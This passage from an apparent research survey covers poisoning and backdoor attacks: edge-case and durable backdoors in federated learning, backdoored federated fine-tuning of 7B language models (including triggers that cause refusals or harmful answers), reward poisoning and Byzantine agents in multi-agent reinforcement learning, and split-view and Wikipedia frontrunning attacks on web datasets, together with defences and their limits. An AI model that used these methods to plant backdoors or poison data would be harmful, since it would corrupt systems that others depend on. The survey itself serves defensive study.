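An attacker can avoid the direct correction by choosing a trigger that doesn't appear in honest clients' data. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues called this an *edge-case backdoor* in *Attack of the Tails* (2020). It uses inputs x that are rare (P(x) ≤ p for some small p) but that the model would normally classify correctly. For example, the researchers labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and sevens from old Swedish church records as ones. Neither kind of picture occurs in the standard training sets.

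These attacks worked when 0.5% to 1% of clients were malicious. When the researchers gave honest clients half of the rare examples with correct labels, the attack weakened but remained fairly strong. Few users would encounter such a trigger, but Wang and colleagues warn that the errors could fall mainly on small groups, such as people whose handwriting is unusual in the places that supply most of the data.

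The attacker can also choose which parameters to change. In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) observe that most of the change in each round of honest training comes from a small number of parameters. Their attacker takes the previous round's global update, finds the k% of parameters that changed most, and trains the backdoor using only the others. Honest clients are then less likely to overwrite the backdoor.

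"Neurotoxin: Durable Backdoors in Federated Learning" measures a backdoor's *lifespan*, the number of rounds after the attacker leaves until its success rate falls below 50%. In one word-prediction test, an ordinary backdoor lasted 11 rounds and a Neurotoxin backdoor lasted 67. With a single common word as the trigger, the ordinary backdoor lasted 32 rounds and the Neurotoxin one 122. In a larger test with 100 clients per round, they lasted 56 and 154 rounds, although only 150 of the 300,000 updates in the training run were malicious.

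Results like these weaken the argument by Shejwalkar and colleagues that attackers of real systems would control too few clients to matter. As Zhang and colleagues point out, that argument was based mainly on untargeted attacks, which have to outweigh honest training on the main task. A backdoor attacker only has to change how the model handles inputs that honest clients rarely see.

### Limiting the length of updates

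Model replacement requires a very large update, which gives the server something to measure. In *norm clipping*, the server shortens any update u whose length exceeds a bound S:

u → u · min(1, S/‖u‖).

According to Wang and colleagues, Sun and others found in 2019 that clipping and a little random noise could largely stop model replacement. These defences don't require the server to decide who is malicious.

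A patient attacker can keep its updates within the clipping bound. Wang and colleagues had the attacker repeatedly pull the model back to within a distance δ of the global model during training, so clipping left the update unchanged. One malicious update every ten rounds was enough to build up the backdoor, and with careful tuning the attack got past all five defences they tried. The lifespans of Neurotoxin's backdoors were also measured with clipping in place.

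Stricter clipping and more noise help, but in tests by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the settings that stopped the attack altogether also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary text. When they combined the two defences in rounds of 1,000 clients, the attack remained effective if the attacker controlled at least 50 of them. In one of these tests, half of their ten trigger sentences needed updates larger than the clipping bound. Noise is somewhat more effective against Neurotoxin, because Neurotoxin uses parameters that otherwise change very little. In one test, weak noise cut the lifespan of its backdoor from 70 rounds to 41, still three times that of an ordinary backdoor.

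Clipping can also reduce the influence of honest clients with unusual data. The global model fits their data badly, so their updates may be long, and clipping shortens them without changing their direction. Noise did more visible harm in Wang and colleagues' experiments, where adding more of it reduced accuracy on correctly labelled Southwest planes more than on ordinary pictures.

### Clustering by direction and adding noise

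An update of normal length can still point in an unusual direction. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) combines a check on direction with clipping and noise. The server first measures the angle between each pair of clients' models, groups similar ones into clusters and removes the outliers. It then clips what remains, averages it and adds random noise to erase any backdoor that got through. Noise alone could erase backdoors, but the amount required would badly damage the model. Filtering and clipping reduce that amount, and Nguyen and colleagues derive a bound on the noise needed.

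The clustering method does not fix the number of clusters in advance. If it did, an attacker could plant at least as many different backdoors as there were clusters, and at least one backdoored model would probably end up in a cluster with honest models.

FLAME assumes that attackers control fewer than half of the clients. Even then, an attacker who knows the check can train to pass it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already described how, with the training objective

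α · L_class + (1 − α) · L_ano.

Here L_class measures the combined error on the main task and the backdoor, L_ano measures how abnormal the model looks to the server's detector, and α sets the balance between them. Nguyen and colleagues accept that no filter can be guaranteed to catch every such model. FLAME's filter therefore tries to remove the models that would do the most damage, and FLAME relies on added noise to counter the rest.

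Honest clients with unusual data may also send updates that point in unusual directions. Wang and colleagues tested Krum after giving one honest client 588 extra, correctly labelled pictures of another airline's planes. Krum excluded both the attacker and this client, and the global model did poorly on those planes. They did not test FLAME, which came later, but a filter based on angles could make the same mistake.

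### Inspecting the finished model

An operator can instead examine the global model after training, even if secure aggregation hides the individual updates. Some detectors search for a small pattern that makes a classifier give the same answer to many different images. Bagdasaryan and colleagues object that Neural Cleanse, a well-known detector of this kind, works only for pixel patterns and classifiers with few classes. Their word predictor chose among 50,000 words, and its triggers were ordinary phrases.

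*Pruning* removes the parts of a network that stay inactive on clean data, because a backdoor may be using them. Wang and colleagues note that this requires clean data that represent all the clients, which are hard to collect without compromising privacy. If the sample leaves out a small group of clients, pruning could remove the parts of the network that serve them.

Wang and colleagues also proved that detection is hard in general. Even if the operator had a function that gave the right answer for every input, deciding whether the trained network ever disagrees with it would be NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. They also constructed networks whose errors occupy such a small region that a gradient-guided search would almost certainly miss them. These are worst-case results, so a detector could still find many of the backdoors that attackers use in practice.

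### Certified limits

CRFL, a method Xie and colleagues published in 2021, offers a guarantee for individual predictions. In each training round, the server limits the size of the global model's parameters and adds random noise to them. When the model is in use, the system runs each input through many noisy copies of it and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a large enough lead, it is provably the one the system would have given without the attack.

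The guarantee holds only for attacks within stated limits on, for example, the number of malicious clients and how far they altered their training data. An attacker who exceeds the limits may still fail, but the proof no longer applies. Wang and colleagues showed that certifying a model against backdoors is at least as hard as certifying it against *adversarial examples*, inputs with small changes designed to fool it.

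Unusual clients will probably get a weaker guarantee. If a model has seen few examples of a certain kind, its noisy copies are more likely to disagree about them, and a prediction that wins the vote only narrowly is not certified. The noise can also lower accuracy on those inputs, as it did for the Southwest planes.

### Fine-tuning language models together

Several organisations can use federated learning to adapt an existing language model to their work. To save computing time, they usually freeze the model and train a small set of added parameters, a method called LoRA. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) attacked three models of about 7 billion parameters each: LLaMA2-7B-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. For LLaMA2-7B-Chat, LoRA trained 16.8 million parameters, not many more than the 10 million in the word predictor of 2018.

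Ten clients took part in all 20 rounds, and up to four were malicious. The table shows the share of test prompts that made LLaMA2-7B-Chat produce the attacker's output. Each range covers five ways of building the backdoor. FreqFed is a defence that uses frequency analysis to look for poisoned updates, and FedGraph is Chen and colleagues' own defence.

| Attacker's goal | Averaging, no trigger | Averaging, trigger | FLAME, trigger | FreqFed, trigger | FedGraph, trigger |
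|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sentiment | 0–3% | 44–92% | 49–88% | 53–94% | 0% |
| Refusing requests | 0–1% | 40–91% | 39–89% | 40–90% | 0–18% |
| Wrong sentiment label | 37–51% | 67–74% | 73–80% | 60–75% | 37–46% |
| Answering harmful requests | 40–47% | 43–57% | 37–55% | 38–53% | 1–21% |

The first two rows show clear backdoors, which FLAME and FreqFed hardly reduced. Negative-sentiment backdoors were weaker on the other two models, with success rates of 18% to 52% on Qwen and 7% to 38% on Mistral under plain averaging. In the last row, however, the model answered harmful requests almost as often without the trigger. The attack seems to have weakened its refusals in general, which an ordinary safety test could detect.

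Chen and colleagues say the older defences fail because malicious clients share a goal and so send similar updates, while honest clients' updates vary with their data. A search for outliers can therefore miss the attackers. FedGraph instead looks for updates that are too similar. It links any two clients whose updates have a cosine similarity above 0.8, describes each client by its position in the resulting network, and discards those whose positions are unusual.

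The paper reports that FedGraph identified clients correctly 95.5% of the time on average and wrongly flagged 2.33% of honest ones. Its abstract puts the remaining attack success below 10%, but several results were higher, including the 18% and 21% in the table. The sentiment-label rates are also above 10%, though close to the rates without a trigger, so little of that backdoor may have survived. FedGraph should be less likely than FLAME to wrongly flag a client with unique data. But it might flag two honest hospitals if their patients are similar enough to produce similar updates, and attackers who know the method could make their updates less alike.

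In 2025, however, Lee and colleagues plotted updates from several recent attacks, including one on a language model, and found that the poisoned updates were outliers, far larger than the clean ones. Their aggregator, RandEigen, relies on this difference in size. Chen and colleagues enlarged their malicious updates by a factor of only 1.2, which leaves much less for a size check to detect.

A backdoor can also enter through honest clients. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, consider an attacker who plants poisoned examples in public or crowd-sourced data that clients use. They fine-tuned Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B on question-answering data with ten clients for 100 rounds. When 10% of the examples were poisoned and spread across the clients, the models gave the attacker's answer to 93% to 99.5% of questions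 containing the trigger. With only 2% poisoned, the success rate was still above 70%, with little loss of accuracy on clean questions. The word "Firstly" worked about as well as a nonsense trigger.

The attack's success rate depended heavily on how many clients had poisoned data. When 10% of each affected client's examples were poisoned, the success rate was below 1% with one client in ten affected and above 60% with four in ten. Krum and FreqFed kept it near zero as long as fewer than half of the clients were affected, although the abstract describes existing defences as fundamentally ineffective. Both defences failed once most clients were affected, which could easily happen if everyone downloads the same public dataset.

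FreqFed worked for Zhao and colleagues with up to four affected clients in ten, but mostly failed for Chen and colleagues with up to four malicious ones. This may be because Zhao and colleagues gave all clients data from the same source, which made affected clients stand out, whereas Chen and colleagues gave them different mixtures. Raj P V and colleagues note that such differences in data and attack settings generally make defences harder to compare.

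In these larger models too, accuracy on clean inputs does not reveal a backdoor, and malicious clients are hard to tell from merely different ones. The experiments did not test model replacement by a single client. Four malicious clients in ten, each scaling its update by 1.2, contribute 4 × 1.2/10 = 0.48 of a full backdoored update in every round, so they don't need to scale their updates by 100. The results therefore apply best to a small group of organisations and provide little evidence about one attacker among thousands of phones.

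It is also unclear how long such a backdoor would last. The attackers in Chen and colleagues' study were active from the first round onwards, and the poisoned data in Zhao and colleagues' main tests stayed in use throughout. The largest model in the Neurotoxin experiments was a version of GPT-2 with 120 million parameters, so the backdoor lifespans measured there may not hold for a model with 7 billion.

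## Altered rewards and false messages in multi-agent reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from *rewards*, numbers that measure how good the results of its actions were, rather than from a list of correct answers. At each step it observes the *state* of its surroundings, such as the positions of a robot and nearby obstacles, chooses an *action*, and receives a reward. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time.

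When several agents act together, one agent's reward often depends on what the others do. The agents may also share what they learn, through a common dataset, parameters exchanged with neighbours or a jointly trained policy. An attacker who can alter any of these can change how the agents behave without breaking into them.

### Changing the rewards in a shared dataset

In *offline* reinforcement learning, agents learn from records of past play and can't try new actions. *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who edits the rewards in these records before the agents see them. Each record holds the state, the actions of all n agents and their rewards. An agent can see every agent's actions but only its own rewards.

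The attacker wants each agent i to adopt a target action t_i and assumes very little about how the agents learn. The only assumption is that an agent will choose an action that is better than all its others whatever the other agents do. Such an action is called *dominant*. The altered average rewards R′ must therefore satisfy

R′_i(t_i, a_−i) ≥ R′_i(a_i, a_−i) + ι

for every other action a_i and every combination a_−i of the other agents' actions, where ι is a small positive margin.

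Among all the sets of altered rewards that meet these conditions, the attacker looks for the one with the smallest total absolute change. Each condition is a linear inequality in the altered rewards, because an average is a sum divided by a fixed number. The total is also linear once an extra variable is added for the size of each change. The problem is therefore a *linear programme*, which standard software can solve efficiently.

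Suppose two agents each get a reward of 1 if both choose A and 0 otherwise, and the dataset contains each of the four combinations once. The attacker wants B to give each agent a reward at least 0.1 higher than A does, whatever the other agent chooses. The table shows one of the smallest changes to an agent's rewards that would achieve this.

| Own action, other's action | True reward | Altered reward | Size of change |
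|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| B, A | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| A, B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the other agent chooses A, the attacker needs 1.1 to close a gap of 1 and add the margin. If the other agent chooses B, both actions give a reward of 0, so the attacker needs only the margin of 0.1. The total is 1.2 per agent, or 2.4 for both. Agents that learn from the altered data will both choose B, and each will get 0 instead of 1 in the real game.

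A smaller attack would raise only the reward for (B, B), by 0.1 per agent. Each agent would then prefer B if it expected the other to choose B, but would still prefer A if it expected the other to choose A. The attacker makes the remaining 1.1 of changes so that the attack does not depend on those expectations.

If each combination appears 100 times, the total change to the rewards rises to 120 per agent, but the attack becomes easier to hide. The attacker can change 55 of the rewards for (A, A) from 1 to 0, 55 of those for (B, A) from 0 to 1, and 10 of those for (B, B) from 0 to 1. The averages are the same as in the table, and every altered record contains a reward that is possible in the game. Different rewards for the same pair of actions would still look suspicious in a game without randomness, unless the measurements were noisy.

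This example leaves out sampling uncertainty. Wu and colleagues assume that a careful learner knows each average only to within ρ, which shrinks as records accumulate. The lowest plausible reward for B must then exceed the highest plausible reward for A, so each gap grows by 2ρ. If we ignore any limits on the size of rewards, the 1.2 becomes 1.2 + 4ρ.

The attack also requires the dataset to contain every combination of actions in every state. If even one is missing, there are some learners the attacker can't be sure of misleading by changing rewards.

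### How the cost grows

For a game with one step, Wu and colleagues prove that the minimum attack cost is between N_min Δ and N_max Δ. Δ is the sum of the gaps the attacker must close (plus a minor correction), and N_min and N_max are the fewest and most times any combination appears. In the example, Δ is 2.4 and every combination appears equally often, so the bounds are equal. If the target actions are already dominant by the required margin, the minimum cost is zero.

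An attacker who considers each agent separately may change rewards unnecessarily. Suppose an agent's first action earns a reward of 3 and its second earns 2 if the other agent acts one way, but they earn 1 and 0 otherwise. The first action is better by 1 in either case, so no attack is needed to make the agent choose it. An attacker who ignored the other agent would see only that the first action sometimes earns 1 and the second sometimes earns 2.

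In longer games, an action also affects later rewards, so the attacker works backwards from the last step, and uncertainty accumulates along the way. The problem is still a linear programme. With H steps and rewards between −b and b, a solution is guaranteed if the margin ι satisfies ι ≤ 2b − (H + 1)ρ for every ρ in the dataset, where ρ is the uncertainty in an average reward. For ten steps, b = 1 and ι = 0.1, each average must be known to within about 0.17.

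The total change an attacker must make to the rewards can grow exponentially with the number of agents, because each agent's target action must earn it more than its alternatives for every combination of the other agents' actions. With two agents and two actions each, there are four gaps to close. With ten agents there are 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120. This growth offers the defender limited protection because the dataset grows too, and with ten agents it must contain all 1,024 combinations of actions with ten rewards each. In both cases there is one gap for every two rewards, so the required change doesn't grow relative to the size of the dataset.

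The paper contains proofs but no experiments. Wu and colleagues knew of no defence for this setting and suggested that robust statistics might provide one.

### An agent that ignores its neighbours

Agents can also share what they learn while they are still acting. In *consensus-based* learning, each agent receives a private reward, but they all try to maximise the team's average. Every agent keeps its own estimates of the team's average reward and of how valuable each state is. In each round, agent i adjusts its parameters to fit its own latest reward, which gives ṽ_i. It then takes a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' parameters,

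v_i ← Σ_j c_ij ṽ_j,

where the weights c_ij add up to 1. Repeating this spreads information about everybody's rewards without revealing the rewards themselves.

*Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, 2021) considers one agent that skips the averaging by setting its own weight to 1. The agent keeps sending parameters fitted only to its own rewards.

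To see the effect, take five agents that are estimating a single number, the team's average reward for some action. Four honest agents receive 0 and the fifth receives 10, so the right answer is 2. All the honest agents' weights are 1/5. The fifth agent ignores the others, and its estimate stays at 10. If the honest agents start with the same estimate x and only average, x changes in each round to

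(4x + 10)/5.

The estimate's distance from 10 shrinks by a fifth each round. Starting from 0, the estimate is 2 after one round and 8.9 after ten, and it keeps approaching 10.

The honest agents' own rewards pull the estimate back towards 0, but too weakly to reach it. If each agent moves a fraction α of the way towards its own reward before averaging, the estimate settles at 10/(1 + 4α), which is 7.1 for α = 0.1 and 9.6 for α = 0.01. The consensus algorithm reduces α towards zero so that learning can converge, which brings the estimate back to 10.

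Figura and colleagues prove more generally that, with linear estimates and a network that is connected on average, all the agents' parameters converge to the adversary's. The agents' policies then maximise the adversary's objective, at least locally. The adversary doesn't have to misreport its own rewards, though it can invent rewards to steer the team towards a different objective. Comparing the honest agents' copies of the parameters would not expose the attack, because the copies end up identical.

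In a small accompanying test, five agents moved around a 6 by 6 grid, each trying to reach its own destination without collisions. They used neural networks instead of the linear estimates in the proof. After 200 training episodes, all five reached their destinations in a run without an adversary, but only the adversary reached its destination in a run with one.

### Resilient consensus

One remedy is to discard extreme values before averaging. Figura, Lin and colleagues (2021) use a method of this kind in *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. An honest agent removes up to H of the largest values above its own and up to H of the smallest values below its own, then averages the rest. In the five-agent example with H = 1, each honest agent discards the 10, and the estimate stays at 0, the correct average for the four honest agents.

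The method works only if the network has at most H Byzantine agents and is *(2H + 1)-robust*. The paper's abstract allows up to H Byzantine agents among each honest agent's neighbours, but the proofs assume at most H in the whole network. A network is (2H + 1)-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent that receives values from at least 2H + 1 agents outside its group. That agent discards at most 2H values, so it always keeps at least one from outside.

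Without this condition, the defence can preserve drift between honest agents' copies even when no attacker is present. In a network of two groups of ten, for example, every agent might hear from its whole group and from one agent in the other group. If everyone in one group holds 0, everyone in the other holds 10, and H = 1, each agent discards the only outside value it receives, so averaging never brings the groups together.

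The condition also requires at least 4H + 1 agents, even if they all hear from each other, so tolerating one attacker takes at least five agents. With only 4H, one could divide them into equal halves, and no agent would hear from more than 2H agents in the other half.

Trimming each parameter separately, as the trimmed mean does, can still give a bad estimate. In an example from Figura and colleagues, three honest agents receive rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in one state and −3, −2 and −1 in another. A Byzantine agent sends fixed parameters, and although each parameter stays within an acceptable range, their combination raises the trimmed estimate for the first state above 3, the highest reward any honest agent receives there.

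The method therefore trims a different quantity. For the current state, an agent uses each neighbour's parameters to calculate a single number, how far that neighbour's latest experience would move the estimate, and then trims and averages these numbers. An attacker can send any list of parameters, but only one number derived from it affects each update. The neural-network version does this only for the output layer and still uses an ordinary trimmed mean for the hidden layers.

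The proof for the linear version shows that the honest agents' policies converge to somewhere near a local optimum, which may not be the best policy, provided that the attackers' behaviour eventually settles. The distance from that optimum depends partly on how much the honest agents' rewards differ. If they all receive the same reward, their shared estimates converge as they would without false messages. The method protects only the messages, so a Byzantine agent can still obstruct the other agents through its actions.

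The test again used a 6 by 6 grid and five agents, the smallest possible team for H = 1. Depending on the case, one agent ignored the others, sent constant values or deliberately worked against the team. The honest agents did poorly in all three cases without trimming, but learned near-optimal policies with H = 1. Trimming made almost no difference when there was no attack. The results are averages of five runs.

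### Federated reinforcement learning

Agents with a central server can train one policy by federated learning. Each agent tries the current policy in its own copy of the environment and sends the server an update based on the rewards it received. A malicious update can do additional harm here because the changed policy leads the agents into different states, which changes the data they learn from next.

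FedPG-BR is an aggregation rule designed for federated reinforcement learning. It compares the length and direction of each update with those of the median update, averages the updates that pass, and combines the result with an update that the server computes from its own trials. Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, defeated this rule with updates chosen to turn the combined update as far as possible from the direction it would have had without the attack. Earlier attacks that ignored direction had failed.

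The experiments used 30 agents, nine of them malicious, on standard control problems. In Cart Pole, where the policy moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, an attacker who could see every agent's update cut the score under FedPG-BR from 500 to 101.4. An attacker who saw only the malicious agents' updates, but still knew the server's rule, reduced the score to 242.6. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the score under median aggregation fell from 219.3 to −33.3.

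As a defence, Fang and colleagues divide the agents into five groups, train a separate policy in each and let the policies vote on every action. As with RobustRAG's groups of passages, a malicious agent can corrupt only its own group's vote. If the leading action has v_x votes and the runner-up v_y, then, apart from a rule for ties, the outcome is safe against

⌊(v_x − v_y)/2⌋

malicious agents. With the vote in place, FedPG-BR scored 500 in Cart Pole under the same attack.

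The proof doesn't explain that result. Even when all five groups agree, the formula covers only two malicious agents, and the test had nine, enough to put at least one in every group. The robust rule inside each group must account for much of the result. Plain averaging remained vulnerable even with the vote, which supports this explanation.

*When to Intervene?* (Zheng and Chen, October 2026) reports an attack that also weakens the group defence. Malicious agents look for states in which the policy has little preference between actions, and train it to prefer a chosen action there. They then adjust the update to resemble their own past honest updates in size and range. They don't need to know the server's rule or see other agents' updates.

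Ten of the 30 agents were malicious, with two in each of five groups of six. The table shows the average drop in score with the group vote in place. The columns use different scales, so they cannot be compared with each other. In Acrobot, the policy swings up a two-part arm.

| Rule within each group | Lunar Lander | Acrobot | Cart Pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 79.9 | 120.5 | 3.0 |
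| FedPG-BR | 218.8 | 194.8 | 110.6 |
| Median | 175.8 | 151.2 | 8.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 174.0 | 324.0 | 66.4 |

Plain averaging lost the least in every column, as it did in one of the tests of small shifts in ordinary federated learning. Each result is the mean of only three runs, and the runs vary a lot. Without groups, the attacked policy under plain averaging scored 57 points higher in Lunar Lander than the unattacked one.

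The choice of which states to attack seems to matter. In Lunar Lander with FedPG-BR, the attack interfered in 5.7% of states and lowered the score by 218.8 points on average. Interfering in a random 7.2% of states lowered it by 115.9 points. But the random choice did more damage in one of the three test conditions, so the evidence that careful timing helps the attack is suggestive at best.

Zheng and Chen also tried to detect the attack by checking whether an agent's updates kept pointing in an unusual direction. Checking each round separately rejected only about a third of the malicious updates. Accumulating evidence over many rounds raised detection to about 98%, but it also rejected 23% to 32% of honest updates, and some of the damage remained. *Multi-Task Federated Reinforcement Learning with Adversaries* (2021) describes an earlier defence that greatly reduced an adversary's effect,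 although it mistook an honest agent for a probable adversary early in training and corrected this later.

All of these problems are tiny. The policy chooses among two actions in Cart Pole, three in Acrobot and four in Lunar Lander, and Zheng and Chen's network had two layers of 64 units. A fleet of vehicles would face far more varied situations, and the updates from its honest vehicles would probably vary more too.

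### Messages that agents learn to send

In *learned communication*, agents exchange lists of numbers while they act, and training determines both what they send and how they respond. As with model parameters, nobody assigns the numbers a meaning, so an operator can't read a message and judge whether it is true.

*Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025) reviews how communication between agents developed. Early designs connected every pair of agents, while later ones let each agent communicate with only a few others. Fewer connections limit how far a false message can spread, but they leave each agent with fewer other messages to check it against.

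Tu and others (2021) tampered with messages directly by training an attacker to add disturbances to the messages a victim receives. In an attack by Ma and Li (2023), the attacker instead makes one agent act badly to disturb the messages that others receive. Authentication would not stop that attack, since the messages could all be genuine.

One defence, R-MACRL, uses a detector to find abnormal messages and a second model to reconstruct what they should have been. Like the filters for federated updates, the detector could flag an unusual but accurate message as an attack. If only the front vehicle in a convoy can see a blocked lane, the reconstruction might replace its warning with a report of a clear road.

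The 2025 paper objects that defences of this kind add a processing step for abnormal messages but leave the way agents communicate unchanged. It proposes *adversarial training*, which aims to make communication less centralised by having the agents learn to communicate while under attack. This avoids having to label each message as true or false, but the agents' protection then depends on how closely the attacks in training resemble the ones they meet later.

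## Web datasets that change between collection and download

Models can also share knowledge through their training data. Many developers train on the same public datasets, and some of the largest are lists of web addresses. LAION-5B, for instance, lists the addresses and captions of about five billion images. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and copyright and privacy concerns discourage the maintainers from distributing copies. Anyone who wants the dataset therefore has to download the images from the websites that host them.

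The websites listed in a web dataset can change after the maintainers collect it. Two developers who download from the same list of addresses a year apart can end up with different copies, and neither copy may match what the maintainers collected. Most of these changes are not malicious, but *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how an attacker could exploit the gap between collection and download. It also describes a related attack on datasets built from periodic snapshots of Wikipedia.

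### Buying a lapsed domain

Website owners rent their domain names, and if an owner stops paying the registration fee, the domain lapses and anyone can buy it. In a *split-view attack*, the attacker buys a lapsed domain that used to host some of the listed images and serves different images from the same addresses. Everyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the attacker's images, so the attacker doesn't need to know when a download will happen. The attacker can't change the list, including the captions, and developers who downloaded the dataset earlier keep their clean copies.

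In May and August 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten image datasets and checked which of the expired domains were for sale. The table shows six of the datasets. The figures in the last two columns are lower bounds.

| Dataset | Year of release | Images (millions) | Share on lapsed domains | Share buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
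| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |

Older datasets tend to have more lapsed domains. But COYO-700M was already vulnerable when it was released, because some domains had lapsed during the nearly year-long collection. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, by buying lapsed domains for $60 a year.

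To find out how many people an attack would reach, the researchers bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests for a year. They counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains and at least half of its requests to those domains were for that dataset. By this strict definition, they could have poisoned over 800 downloads. They answered every image request with an error message, so nobody received a false image.

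Researchers tested the effect of poisoning by training a CLIP model, which learns to match images with text, on a private copy of LAION-400M. An attacker can't change the captions but can use them to choose which images to replace. To make the model mistake a particular photo for an apple, for example, the researchers replaced 1,000 images whose captions mentioned apples with that photo. Attacks of this kind worked for six of ten target labels. A similar method made a safety filter that relies on CLIP flag nine of ten harmless photos as unsafe. Each attack altered 0.00025% of the dataset, and all twenty were tested in a single training run, for a total of about 0.005%.

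Carlini and colleagues searched for domains that had changed both their owner and their images, and found no sign that anyone had carried out a split-view attack. In CC-3M, the only match belonged to a speculator who was serving advertisements. The search of LAION-400M found none, but it was less thorough, covering a few thousand of the more than 4 million domains that hosted at least one changed image. A small attack could easily have gone unnoticed among so many harmless changes.

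### An edit that outlives its correction

Wikipedia forbids automated copying of its live site but publishes regular snapshots, which many developers use for training. Editors revert about half of all vandalism within five minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time is unlikely to be in a snapshot. In *frontrunning*, the attacker edits an article just before it is copied into the snapshot. The snapshot then keeps the false version, though editors may soon correct the live page.

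The attacker has to predict when the snapshot will reach a given article. When Carlini and colleagues studied English Wikipedia, a snapshot began on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. The software worked through the articles in order of their identification numbers, at about the same pace each time. If t_0 is the start of the snapshot and t_i the time at which it reaches article i, then

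t_i ≈ t_0 + (t_i,prev − t_0,prev),

where "prev" marks the times for the previous snapshot. If the last snapshot reached an article nine hours after it began, the next one should also take about nine hours to get there.

Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, publishes when each snapshot starts but not when it reaches each article. An article's edit history narrows down that time, because the snapshot must have reached the article after the last edit it includes and before the first edit it leaves out. Edits to neighbouring articles in the queue narrow the range further. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could time an edit to within an hour, on average, of when the snapshot reaches the article.

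About 32% of reversions took longer than an hour. The attacker must also allow for errors in predicting the snapshot time, since an edit that comes too late misses the snapshot. Using cautious assumptions about both reversions and timing errors, the researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were more vulnerable, with estimates as high as 25.3%. Snapshots of small editions finish sooner, so their timing is easier to predict.

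These estimates come from past edits and snapshots. The researchers made no malicious edits, and they expect account blocks and limits on editing speed would prevent an attack on this scale. However, an attacker interested in only a few articles could repeat an edit until a snapshot included it.

Every developer receives the same false text, so comparing their copies would not reveal the attack. Comparing the snapshot with the live site a day later would show the correction, along with all the ordinary edits made since the snapshot.

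### Hashes, delays and their costs

Maintainers can prevent split-view attacks by publishing a *cryptographic hash* with each address. A hash function H turns a file x_i into a short code h_i = H(x_i) that changes if even one bit of the file changes. The developer downloads x_i′ from the same address and keeps it only if H(x_i′) = h_i. The check also works if the new owner of a domain sends different images to different developers.

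Checking images against their original hashes also rejects harmless changes. Carlini and colleagues had a copy of the original CC-3M images, downloaded in 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of the 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The other 1.8 million had changed, for example through resizing or conversion to a new file format. A developer who insisted on exact matches would have been left with a third of the dataset. *Perceptual hashes*, which COYO-700M uses, tolerate small changes to an image, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the original's perceptual hash.

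A hash confirms only that an image has not changed since the maintainer computed the hash. It cannot show that the original image matched its caption. If an attacker had already bought the domain by then, the attacker's image would pass the check.

After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of CC-3M, Conceptual 12M and four LAION datasets published hashes. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, which made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. Earlier experience suggests that many developers will skip the check. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them. Three large datasets released in 2023, after the attack was public, had no hashes.

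That count of adopters dates from the 2024 version of the paper, but developers still rebuild datasets from lists of addresses. *Theia* (2026) describes downloading 100,000 images for Incidents1M, a dataset of disaster photographs that is public only as labels and addresses. The download software skipped dead links and rejected incomplete files and error pages, but those checks would not catch an intact image from a domain's new owner. The maintainers of *Public Domain 12M* (2024) stored their own copies of the images, partly because other people can change what a web link returns. They could do so because the images are free of copyright, which is not true of most images on the web.

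Reviewers of Carlini and colleagues' paper objected that the split-view attack works only on datasets that lack standard protection. The researchers replied that every large dataset released in the previous decade lacked it, and that maintainers have a good reason not to require hashes, because requiring them loses data.

Frontrunning needs a remedy other than hash checks, because the poisoned snapshot is the official copy and its hash would match. Wikipedia could visit its articles in random order when it takes a snapshot. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to revert vandalism (a few very slow cases raise the average), so a snapshot spread evenly over 24 hours would have a chance of about 2.5/24, or 10%, of including a given malicious edit. This assumes that the attacker doesn't restore the edit from another account.

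Alternatively, Wikipedia could delay each snapshot by a day and apply any corrections trusted editors make in that time. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this would remove 90% of vandalism, compared with 50% after a five-minute delay. The snapshot would be slightly older, and subtle falsehoods on rarely read pages could still remain. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the vulnerability before the paper came out, but Carlini and colleagues don't mention any change to the snapshots.

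### How many documents are enough

The danger of an attacker controlling 0.01% of a dataset depends on how much poisoned data an attack needs. Earlier studies of language models usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so on that assumption they should be harder to poison.

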